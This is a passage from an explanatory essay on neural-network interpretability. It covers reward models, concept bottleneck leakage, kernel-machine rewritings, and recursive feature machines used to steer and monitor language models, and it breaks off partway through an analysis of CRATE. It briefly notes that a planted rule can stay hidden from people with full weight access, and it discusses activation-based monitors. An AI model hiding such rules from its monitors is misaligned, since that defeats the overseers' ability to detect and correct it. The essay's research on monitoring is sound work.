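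Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth's post that its point was true and important but its title was too strong. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the one with five is easier to interpret. If one needs a trillion and the other a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice. The threshold unit with weights (1, 1) and b = 1.5 supports Byrnes's point about size, since a person given those three numbers without labels could write out all four input cases and recognise AND. Søgaard also treats size as a source of opacity. Byrnes expects that probabilistic models would have billions of unlabelled nodes too if someone scaled them up to general intelligence.

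A different reply came from xuan, a doctoral student at MIT working on probabilistic programming, who separated readable names from readable structure. In many systems that learn programs or probabilistic models from data, people design the possible parts in advance so that a person can understand each one. One such system describes a series of measurements by combining components for repeating patterns, linear trends and sudden changes. Even if the component for repeating patterns were named with a random string, a reader could still tell from its mathematical type that the series repeats.

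This answers part of Wentworth's argument, because here the algorithmic form limits what a learned part can mean. Hand-built models can also connect a label directly to the world. If the value of "season" comes from a calendar and the value of "rain" from a gauge, anyone can inspect the code that makes the connection. A deep network has no such code for its internal features.

However, designers can restrict the parts this way only if they already know what kinds of parts the problem needs. xuan accepted that the restriction might reduce performance in some areas, such as recognising low-level visual patterns. xuan offered the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as examples of large models that are far more interpretable than neural networks, but people wrote both by hand. Wentworth's comparison is harder to rebut for a model that has to learn its own parts from raw data.

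### A linear layer on a deep network

Reward models are a practical case. A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. To build one, they usually take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach a linear layer that outputs a single number, r = w·φ(prompt, answer). People then compare pairs of answers, and training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. A common loss is:

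L = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

In a typical network with eight billion weights, φ consists of 4,096 numbers, so the linear layer holds roughly one in every two million weights. Reading all 4,096 of its weights would show how much each feature adds to the score but not what the feature measures. A feature with a large weight could track accurate answers, long answers, flattering answers or some mixture of these. A different set of 4,096 features, with different weights, could also give every answer exactly the same score, just as x₁ − x₂ could replace x₁.

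A linear model with unreadable features lacks simulatability and decomposability, and usually algorithmic transparency too. Developers normally train the layers below together with the linear layer, so the proof that training settles on one solution doesn't apply. If they freeze the lower layers and train only the linear one, much the same proof does apply, and training is guaranteed to find the best weights for the given features, whatever those features measure.

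The signal-and-noise example applies here too. Suppose one feature rises with both the accuracy and the length of an answer, and another rises with length alone. If people care only about accuracy, training will put a negative weight on the length feature to cancel the effect of length on the mixed one, and the reward model's score will not depend on length. Someone who knew that the second feature measured length, and saw its negative weight, might wrongly conclude that the model penalises long answers.

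### When a named unit carries other information

One way to get readable features is to train a network to produce them. A concept bottleneck model (Koh et al., 2020) first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts. For example, it might identify a bird's species from its wing colour and beak shape. Some reward models similarly score qualities such as correctness and verbosity before combining the scores.

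The names are trustworthy only if each unit carries information about only its own concept. Researchers have found that units often carry more, which they call leakage. Leakage can happen when a unit outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a unit for "is 4" outputs 0.2 for a picture of a 9, which looks a little like a 4, and 0.001 for a picture of a 0. Both values round to "no", but a later layer can use the exact values to tell the 9 from the 0.

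*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the only two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". Both were independent of the task, so correct yes-or-no labels would have been useless for it, but the two predicted probabilities together carried enough information for good performance. The values of the "is 4" unit roughly preserved the direction along which the digit images vary most. Adding more units for random concepts increased the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric explanation in which the part of the model that predicts concepts projects each image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the structure of the images.

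*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives an exact definition:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer y, c stands for the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ stands for the probabilities. Leakage is the amount by which the probabilities reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values. Passing on only the rounded values removes this kind of leakage but discards useful information about how confident the model is in each concept.

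Leakage is hard to measure. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a leakage measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

A newer test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about any image. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten image categories. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test and a second one to several models. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. Another, LF-CBM, leaked strongly, because its final layer picked up information about the category from the continuous values of the concepts. Leakage is therefore avoidable, but sensible concept names are not evidence that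 a model avoids it.

Some designers also deliberately add unnamed units to the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that these units let information about the task bypass the named concepts.

The experiments used image classifiers and synthetic data, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models, but the mechanism could be the same. A unit trained to score correctness might also carry information about tone, and the final layer would use that information if it helped predict which answers people prefer.

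### Features with meanings before training

A linear model with well-chosen features can be entirely readable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a score for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. The score has five features, three about prior arrests and two about age, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Among people with no prior arrests, a 20-year-old scores 1, which means a risk of 50 per cent, and a 45-year-old scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9 per cent. A learning algorithm chose the features and weights, but a defendant's lawyer could check the sum by hand and dispute any part of it.

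Rudin argues that such models need not be less accurate than complicated ones. When the data are structured and the features are naturally meaningful, deep networks and other complex classifiers often perform about as well as simple ones, once someone has prepared the data properly. Rudin's best-known comparison is with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years in the following cases:

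- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

In every other case, the rules predict no arrest. The algorithm that found these rules minimises the share of training cases they misclassify plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but the algorithm solved it for these data in under a minute.

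Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and trying again. The most accurate final models were sparse and had meaningful features. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If people make errors in 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

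Rudin is sceptical of the usual alternative, which is to keep the complicated model and explain it by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The weight on race in ProPublica's model therefore doesn't show that COMPAS itself uses race. COMPAS's documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if the company published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity.

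Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single error matters less. Both works recognise that interpretable models can take extra effort. Rudin acknowledges that they require more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them.

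The case is convincing for courts, lenders and power companies, whose records already contain ages, debts and inspection dates. Meaningful features make a model's rules easy to find and debate, but they do not make the model fair, since a rule about prior arrests can affect racial groups differently without mentioning race. The case is weaker where the useful features are not in the records. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Text presents the same difficulty. Each word of an answer has a meaning, but the text does not come with a feature for whether the answer is correct or merely flattering. A reward model has to compute such features from the words, and nearly all of its eight billion weights are used for this.

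## What does rewriting a network as a kernel machine explain?

Unlike a linear model, a kernel machine does without an explicit list of features. It predicts from the training examples themselves, and an example counts for more the more it resembles the new input:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

A kernel machine uses a kernel k to score how similar a new input is to each training input xᵢ, then adds up the scores, each weighted by a coefficient αᵢ. Researchers have proved that many trained neural networks can be rewritten in roughly this form. This might make the networks easier to interpret. For example, a bank could explain a refused loan by pointing to similar applicants who had defaulted. Whether this works depends on how much of what the network learned is in the coefficients and how much is in the kernel.

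### A prediction from two examples

Suppose a kernel machine has two training examples. The input 0 has the output 0, and the input 1 has the output 1. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Between the inputs 0 and 1 it is about 0.37. Without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), the machine has to reproduce both examples exactly:

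α₁ + 0.37α₂ = 0
0.37α₁ + α₂ = 1

The solution is α₁ ≈ −0.43 and α₂ ≈ 1.16. A new input of 0.5 is equally far from both examples, with a similarity of exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 to each, so the prediction is:

f(0.5) ≈ 0.78 × (−0.43) + 0.78 × 1.16 ≈ 0.57

A reader can trace every step, but even here the coefficients need careful interpretation. The example at 0 has an output of 0, yet its coefficient is negative because it cancels the 0.43 that the other example contributes there. Similarly, a linear model can put a large weight on a channel that contains no signal.

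The choice of kernel matters more. Here are three machines trained on the same two examples:

| Kernel | α₁ | α₂ | f(0.5) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(x − x′)²) | −0.43 | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| exp(−100(x − x′)²) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 + xx′ | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

All three kernel machines fit the training data perfectly, but at an input of 3, one predicts 3 and the others predict nearly 0. The training data doesn't determine which prediction is right. The difference comes from the choice of kernel, which fixes how similar any two inputs are before training.

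A kernel machine is a linear model in the features defined by its kernel. Every kernel is a dot product of features, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), so the machine's output is w·φ(x) with w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The kernel 1 + xx′ has the features 1 and x. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so people usually work with the kernel directly. If we can't interpret the features of the linear model, then we can't interpret the similarity that the kernel measures either.

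*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes the favourable case, in which the kernel is based on distance, as the Gaussian is. The closest training examples then determine the prediction, and a person can look at them. This works well for loan applicants described by age and income, because people can judge whether two applicants are alike. It works less well for photographs, because shifting a picture of a cat by a few pixels can change more pixel values than swapping in a different animal.

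### A kernel known before training

In a neural network nobody picks a kernel, but gradient descent produces one anyway. Suppose it takes a small step on one training example, xᵢ. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output at xᵢ. The output at some other input x changes too, by an amount that depends on how far the same weights affect both. The neural tangent kernel measures this overlap:

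Θ(x, xᵢ) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂wₚ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wₚ

The sum runs over all the weights. Two inputs are similar in this sense if training on one changes the output for the other.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and studied what happens to it as a network's layers become infinitely wide. They proved that, in this limit, the kernel at the start of training depends only on the network's depth, the function each unit applies and the variance of the starting weights, not on the particular random weights. They also proved that it stays the same during training. An engineer could therefore compute how similarly the network will treat any two inputs before seeing any training data.

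For such a network, the algorithmic form and the starting distribution determine the kernel, and training determines only the coefficients. If the loss is squared error, the fully trained network's prediction, averaged over random starts, matches the result of the two-example calculation above with Θ in place of the Gaussian kernel. A single network's prediction also includes a term that depends on its random start and is zero on the training examples.

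The kernel also determines what the network learns first. Jacot and colleagues split the network's error into patterns across the training examples, each of which shrinks at its own exponential rate. If Θ equaled the Gaussian kernel in the example, the network would correct the average of its two errors about twice as fast as the difference between them. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, the fastest-shrinking pattern had nearly the same value on every image, and the next one shrank about 42 times more slowly. We can therefore learn about the order of learning from the network's form, without inspecting any trained weights.

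Real networks have finite width. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and plotted the kernel before and after. The kernel hardly changed in networks with 10,000 units per layer, but it grew noticeably in those with 500.

A network with only three weights shows how a kernel can take in what the network learns. Let f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and suppose that the correct output is simply x₁, while x₂ is irrelevant and uncorrelated with it. The tangent kernel is:

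Θ(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + v²(x·x′)

If training starts from v = 0.01 and w = (0, 0), the kernel is 0.0001(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′), which weights x₁ and x₂ equally. Gradient descent takes v and w₁ to about 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, so the kernel becomes about 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂. Part of what the network has learned about the importance of x₁ is therefore in the kernel, its measure of similarity between examples.

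*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) describes width as controlling where a network falls between these two regimes. With the weight scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, very wide networks behave like fixed kernel machines, and narrower ones also learn features. The paper cites work showing that a kernel machine using the tangent kernel from the end of training performs as well as the trained network. But computing that kernel requires the trained weights.

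### Weights as a sum of training examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped the requirement of infinite width. The argument needs only that the steps of gradient descent are very small, so that the weights move along a smooth path. At each moment t, a training example changes the output at x by the slope of that example's loss, L′ᵢ(t), times the tangent kernel at that moment. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives:

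f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀ is the model before training. Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the total of Θₜ(x, xᵢ) over the run, and αᵢ as the average of −L′ᵢ, weighted by Θₜ(x, xᵢ). The formula then becomes:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + f₀(x)

The result holds for any architecture. Domingos concluded from it that a deep network's weights can be interpreted simply as a sum of the training examples, with each example represented by the model's gradient at that example. On this view, the network makes a prediction by comparing the new input with all the training examples at once. Domingos argued that this "greatly ameliorates" the networks' lack of interpretability. He also questioned the common belief that deep learning discovers new representations, since the gradients come from a function that engineers defined in advance.

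The last point is overstated. The engineers defined the function's formula, but its gradients also depend on the weights, as the three-weight network shows. The path kernel therefore contains much of what the network learned, and describing it as a predefined set of features leaves this out.

The coefficients are also a problem, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the theorem. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient for all predictions. In Domingos's result, αᵢ is an average weighted by Θₜ(x, xᵢ), so it changes with the test input x. If the network got a training example badly wrong early in the run and nearly right later, the example's coefficient will be large for a test input that resembled it early on and small for one that resembled it only towards the end.

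Any function can be written as a kernel machine if the coefficients may depend on x, because one can set α₁(x) = f(x)/k(x₁, x) and make every other coefficient zero. We therefore learn almost nothing about a function from the fact that it can be written this way. Domingos's coefficients are not arbitrary like these, since they come from a real training run, but they still change with x, so no single list of them could explain every prediction.

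Domingos offers a variant that moves the losses into the kernel and makes every coefficient −1. A kernel has to be symmetric, but this variant's similarity score is not, because it depends on the loss at only one of its two inputs. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, make this objection to a similar formula from another group.

### An exact version, and where it puts the content

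Bell and colleagues corrected the coefficients and removed the assumption of tiny steps. For each actual training step, they average the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, while keeping each training example's gradient at its starting value. The change in the output is then exactly a weighted sum over the training examples, however large the step. Adding these changes to the initial output gives the trained network's output.

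In general, this produces a separate kernel machine for every step. These merge into one if the slope of the loss never changes, which Bell and colleagues show is true of ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If the network's outputs are the logarithms of its class probabilities, the loss is minus the output for the correct class, so its slope is always −1 for that output and 0 for the others, however well the network performs. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which the researchers arranged by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero.

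The proof removes the dependence on the test input, but it leaves coefficients that contain no learned content. Each depends only on an example's label and the size of the training step, both known before training began. Bell and colleagues conclude that nearly all the information the network uses is in the kernel. This is the reverse of an infinitely wide network, where the kernel is known in advance and learning goes into the coefficients.

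Computing this kernel is also far more work than reading the final weights. In a test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved the network after every training step, then computed gradients for every training image at 200 points along each step. When they used only one point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximate formulas, the result did not match the network well. For the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, a single gradient would have 1.6 trillion entries, and the formula needs a gradient for each training example at every step that uses that example.

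They also found that the kernel values of a small network that sorts points into three groups did not follow the ordinary distance between points. In most directions, moving away from the training data made the kernel values higher and the predictions more confident, whereas the Gaussian machine's prediction at 3 had fallen to almost nothing. Most of a training example's contribution to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation rather than a close match with the test input. A list of the most influential examples would therefore be arithmetically accurate but a poor explanation, because the reader could not see how they were similar.

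The list is also not unique. Bell and colleagues point out that one could replace the straight line between two sets of weights with a path that changes the weights one at a time. The outputs would stay the same, but the kernel would change, and so could the share of a prediction that each training example receives.

No rewriting of a model is guaranteed to expose everything in it. Under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a rule in a simple model that may stay hidden even from people with full access to its weights.

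### A kernel machine that learns what to compare

Since so much of the content ends up in the kernel, it would help to have a kernel whose learned part a person can inspect. The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, comes closest. (*Science* published a version of their work in 2024.) It puts everything the kernel learns into one table of numbers, M, with a row and a column for each input:

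k(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M stretches or shrinks the space in which the kernel measures distance. Training alternates between two calculations:

1. With M held fixed, find the coefficients α that fit the training data. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so every input counts equally.
2. Take the gradient of the resulting function f at each training example, which records how much a small change in each input would change the output, and compute a new M from these gradients:

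M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This formula is the average gradient outer product. Each number on the diagonal of M is the average squared effect of one input. For f = 3x₁, for example, the gradient is always (3, 0), so M has a 9 in the diagonal entry for x₁ and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, the kernel does not depend on x₂.

On a benchmark of 121 tabular datasets, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy. The same type of kernel with M fixed at its starting value averaged 83.8 per cent, and neural networks averaged 79.4 per cent. Learning M therefore added about 1.6 percentage points, and even the fixed kernel did better than the networks on these mostly small problems.

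Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that ordinary networks do something equivalent. If W is the matrix of a layer's weights, WᵀW shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. They hypothesised that training makes WᵀW proportional to the network's own M for that layer. In networks that recognised smiles, neckties, rosy cheeks and stubble in photographs of faces, the correlation between WᵀW and M for the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998. Computing M requires only the network's outputs and how they respond to changes in the input, so M can be used to learn something about the first layer without reading any weights.

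A network trained to detect lipstick was right 90.8 per cent of the time, but M unexpectedly showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. To check, the researchers gave every face in the test set the lips of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. This confirmed that the network had learned to rely on the eyes, which no one could have inferred from its architecture or training objective.

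M also tracks learning that training accuracy does not show. In another experiment, a small star in the corner of each picture indicated whether the picture contained a truck or an aeroplane. A recursive feature machine fitted the training pictures perfectly in every round, but its accuracy on new pictures rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent as M came to concentrate on the star.

M also has clear limits. It showed that the lipstick network's evidence was in the eyes, but not whether that evidence was make-up or something else about them. M is the same for a function and its negative. It can also miss how inputs combine. Take two inputs that are each 1 or −1, and let f = x₁x₂, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), and averaged over the four possible cases M is the identity matrix, which is also its value before training. M would therefore be the same for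 a machine that had learned "the inputs agree", one that had learned "the inputs differ" and one that had learned nothing.

Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If an input matters for only one training example in a thousand, M divides its squared effect by a thousand, and a rule that no example triggers may not show up in M at all.

The link between M and the weights is also less general than the face results suggest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved it only under restrictive conditions. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) restates it for networks with one hidden layer using the square root of M. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved that the right power depends on depth and is 1/L for linear networks with L layers. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but violate the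 relation. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different relation from the fact that the loss is flat where training converges. In five-layer networks trained on digits and small photographs, this relation generally matched the weights better than M did. M is good evidence of which inputs a given network responds to, but one cannot always infer from it what the weights contain.

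### Looking for concepts in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used recursive feature machines to search for concepts inside language models. The machine's input is the language model's activations, the internal values that a layer produces while processing a prompt. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, a search for "conspiracy theorist" might use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that are not. For each layer, the researchers train a machine to tell the two sets apart and take the main direction of its M (the top eigenvector) as the concept's vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the layer's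 activations should make the concept stronger in the model's answers, and subtracting it should make it weaker. M doesn't determine the vector's sign, so the sign has to come from the labelled prompts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), for example, flips the vector if it correlates negatively with the labels.

The researchers looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and famous people. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude because the method needs access to activations.

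The vectors were often useful. Beaglehole and colleagues used one to make Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, answer questions about Isaac Newton as if they were about the American football player Cam Newton. They also used the activations to detect harmful content. On one benchmark, with activations from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, a recursive feature machine on the best single layer reached an F1 score of 0.85. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A linear (logistic) classifier reached 0.73 on its best layer, and GPT-4o, as a judge, reached only 0.13. On a test for untruthful answers, the recursive feature machine barely beat the linear classifier, 0.909 to 0.907.

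M here describes the recursive feature machine, a predictor separate from the language model. It indicates which differences in the activations help to separate two sets of prompts, but the language model might not use those differences. Steering is the better test, because a vector that reliably changes the answers affects the computation. But Beaglehole and colleagues are puzzled that steering works as well as it does. English and Chinese text are easy to tell apart, and there was no reason to expect that the direction separating them would also make a model translate. They show with a simple diagram that the best direction for detecting a difference can differ greatly from the best one for producing it, and they call the connection between the two a fundamental open question.

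The results also depend heavily on small choices. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the search for the same 512 concepts in the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply, and the researchers varied which of the four they took the activations from. The table gives the share of concepts they could steer successfully.

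| Token that supplied the activations | Fears | Academic experts | Moods | Average of all five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reply's header | 74.5% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

The earlier work used the marker that closes the header. Someone relying on that marker might have concluded that the model had no usable representation of most fears, but moving two tokens back would have found one for about three-quarters of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the average to 78.2 per cent by choosing, in each layer, the token with the most attention to the words introducing the concept. They reached about 95 per cent by also replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of that attention. The language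 model's weights were the same throughout, so a failed search is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

It is less clear whether the kernel machine itself is responsible for these results. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared the kernel machine's concept vectors with ordinary linear classifiers on financial texts, which experts had labelled by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The linear classifiers were more accurate in every comparison across four language models. On social topics, the best linear classifier was right 92.2 per cent of the time and the best concept vector 86.8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the linear method, because Hazenoot and colleagues trained a second model to combine the linear classifiers' scores from different layers but only averaged the concept vectors'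 scores. They also tested only the vectors, not the full kernel predictor, which can use nonlinear patterns. Still, a kernel is not needed to explain a direction that a plain linear model finds at least as well.

The theory of recursive feature machines is slowly catching up with their use. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) studies a linear version because it is easier to analyse, while people already use the full version to monitor and steer AI models.

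All of these searches start with a concept that a person has named and written prompts for. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that older methods were like fishing with a big net, whereas this one goes in "with bait for the right species of fish". Starting from a chosen concept makes the method fast and useful for checking whether a model represents, for example, a fear of marriage, but it would not find a tendency that nobody had thought to look for.

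## Does deriving an architecture from an objective reveal what it learns?

Researchers can rewrite a network as a kernel machine after someone has designed it. Some instead start with an objective and derive the layers from it, so that every operation has a known purpose before training starts. They usually do this by unrolling an optimisation algorithm, with each layer performing one step.

Suppose the task is to approximate a number x by a number z that cannot be negative, with a small penalty for making z large. The objective is to minimise ½(x − z)² + λz, and an algorithm can do this by repeating one step:

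z ← ReLU(z + η(x − z) − ηλ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The step moves z towards x and then subtracts a fixed amount. With x = 1, λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, z goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, approaching the best value of 0.8. With x = 0.1, z stays at 0 because the penalty outweighs the benefit of a closer match.

Each step consists of multiplications, additions and a ReLU, like a typical layer of a neural network. Three steps in a row therefore make a three-layer network, which outputs 0.7 when x is 1. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun unrolled an algorithm of this kind in 2010. When z is a long list of numbers, the steps contain matrices, and training can set their values. The network then has the form of a known algorithm, but its matrices are learned weights like those in any other network.

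### The objective behind CRATE

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, used unrolling to derive a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They called it CRATE, for "coding rate transformer", and trained it to classify photographs. CRATE cuts a photograph into patches, or tokens, and represents each as a list of d numbers. Z is the table of all N lists. The layers should change Z so as to maximise what Yu and colleagues call sparse rate reduction:

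R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) is the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to store the tokens to a precision of ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

The determinant (det) grows with the volume over which the tokens spread, so a high R(Z) means that the tokens are varied. Rᶜ(Z; U) is the coding rate when the tokens are stored with K specialised codes, one for each subspace. A subspace is a small set of directions among the d available, and the matrix Uₖ lists the p directions of subspace k. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens projected onto each subspace, calculated with p in place of d. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalised. The ideal representation is therefore spread out as a whole, has a low coding rate within the subspaces and is mostly zeros.

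An example with two tokens, each a pair of numbers, shows how the terms interact. Let ε be 1, and let the two subspaces be the horizontal and vertical axes.

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 4 |

Making the tokens identical lowers Rᶜ, but it lowers R more. Rotating the first pair by 45 degrees changes neither rate, so the original pair scores better only because it has fewer non-zero entries.

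### Two steps per layer

Each CRATE layer takes one step to lower Rᶜ and another to make the tokens sparser. For the compression step, Yu and colleagues calculated the gradient of Rᶜ. It contains the inverse of a large matrix, so they replaced it with an approximation that uses only the similarities between tokens:

Z ← (1 − κγ)Z + κγ · MSSA(Z)

Here κ is the step size and γ is p/(Nε²). MSSA stands for multi-head subspace self-attention, which, apart from a constant factor, is:

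MSSA(Z) = Σₖ Uₖ (UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

For each subspace, this formula projects the tokens, compares every pair and uses softmax to turn the similarities into proportions that add up to 1. It then replaces each projected token with an average of all of them, weighted by those proportions, so that similar tokens move closer together. This is almost the same as attention in an ordinary transformer. The main difference is that an ordinary transformer learns separate query and key matrices for the comparison and a value matrix for the average, whereas CRATE uses Uₖᵀ for all three.

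For the other step, Yu and colleagues introduced a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are patterns that can be added together to rebuild any token. They assumed that the patterns are nearly at right angles to one another. Rewriting the tokens in terms of D then barely changes R(Z), so the layer can concentrate on using as few patterns as possible. Counting non-zero entries is hard to optimise, so they penalised the entries' total size instead, which leads to a matrix version of the earlier step for z:

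Z ← ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

This replaces the transformer's other main component, the multi-layer perceptron. (The zeros are in the tokens. Some other researchers train transformers in which most of the weights are zero.)

Yu and colleagues tested whether the layers do these jobs. They measured Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries after each layer, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet samples, and found both mostly fell from layer to layer. Untrained networks did these jobs poorly, and training improved their performance. They concluded that the objective, the architecture and the learned representation "all become white boxes" and are "fully mathematically interpretable".

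They also described CRATE's accuracy as very close to that of the vision transformer (ViT), which is somewhat generous. With about 22 million weights each, CRATE classified 70.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly and ViT 72.4 per cent. The largest CRATE, with 78 million weights, reached 71.3 per cent, slightly below the accuracy of a ViT with under 6 million.

### The hope for a tractable description

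If the claim of full interpretability were true of learned content, it would matter a great deal for AI safety. The LessWrong post *striking implications for learning theory interpretability* discussed the longer version of the paper, later published in a journal as Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2024). It suggested that there might now be a "mathematically tractable description" of what models with this architecture do once trained. People could then reason about a model's behaviour from the quantity it optimises, and perhaps prove some of the premises its safety depends on. The post's author admitted lacking the expertise to assess the paper fully and asked others to check it.

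One reader replied that the paper claimed interpretability but seemed to contain few measurements or concrete examples of it. The author pointed to results on images, including one neuron that responded to animals' heads and another to their legs. But those results came from examining the trained neurons. Sparse rate reduction is a formula about volumes and zeros, so nobody could have derived from it that neurons would respond to heads or legs.

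### A compression step that expands

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) tested whether CRATE's layers follow the objective and traced a problem to the approximation in the attention step. The derivation shrinks the tokens Z by multiplying them by 1 − κγ before adding the attention term, but the layer that Yu and colleagues defined omits this step and computes Z + MSSA(Z).

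This omission reverses the effect of the step. Rᶜ is a sum of terms of the form ½ ln e, where each e is at least 1 and is larger when the tokens are more spread out in a subspace. For values of e near 1:

ln e ≈ (e − 1) − ½(e − 1)²

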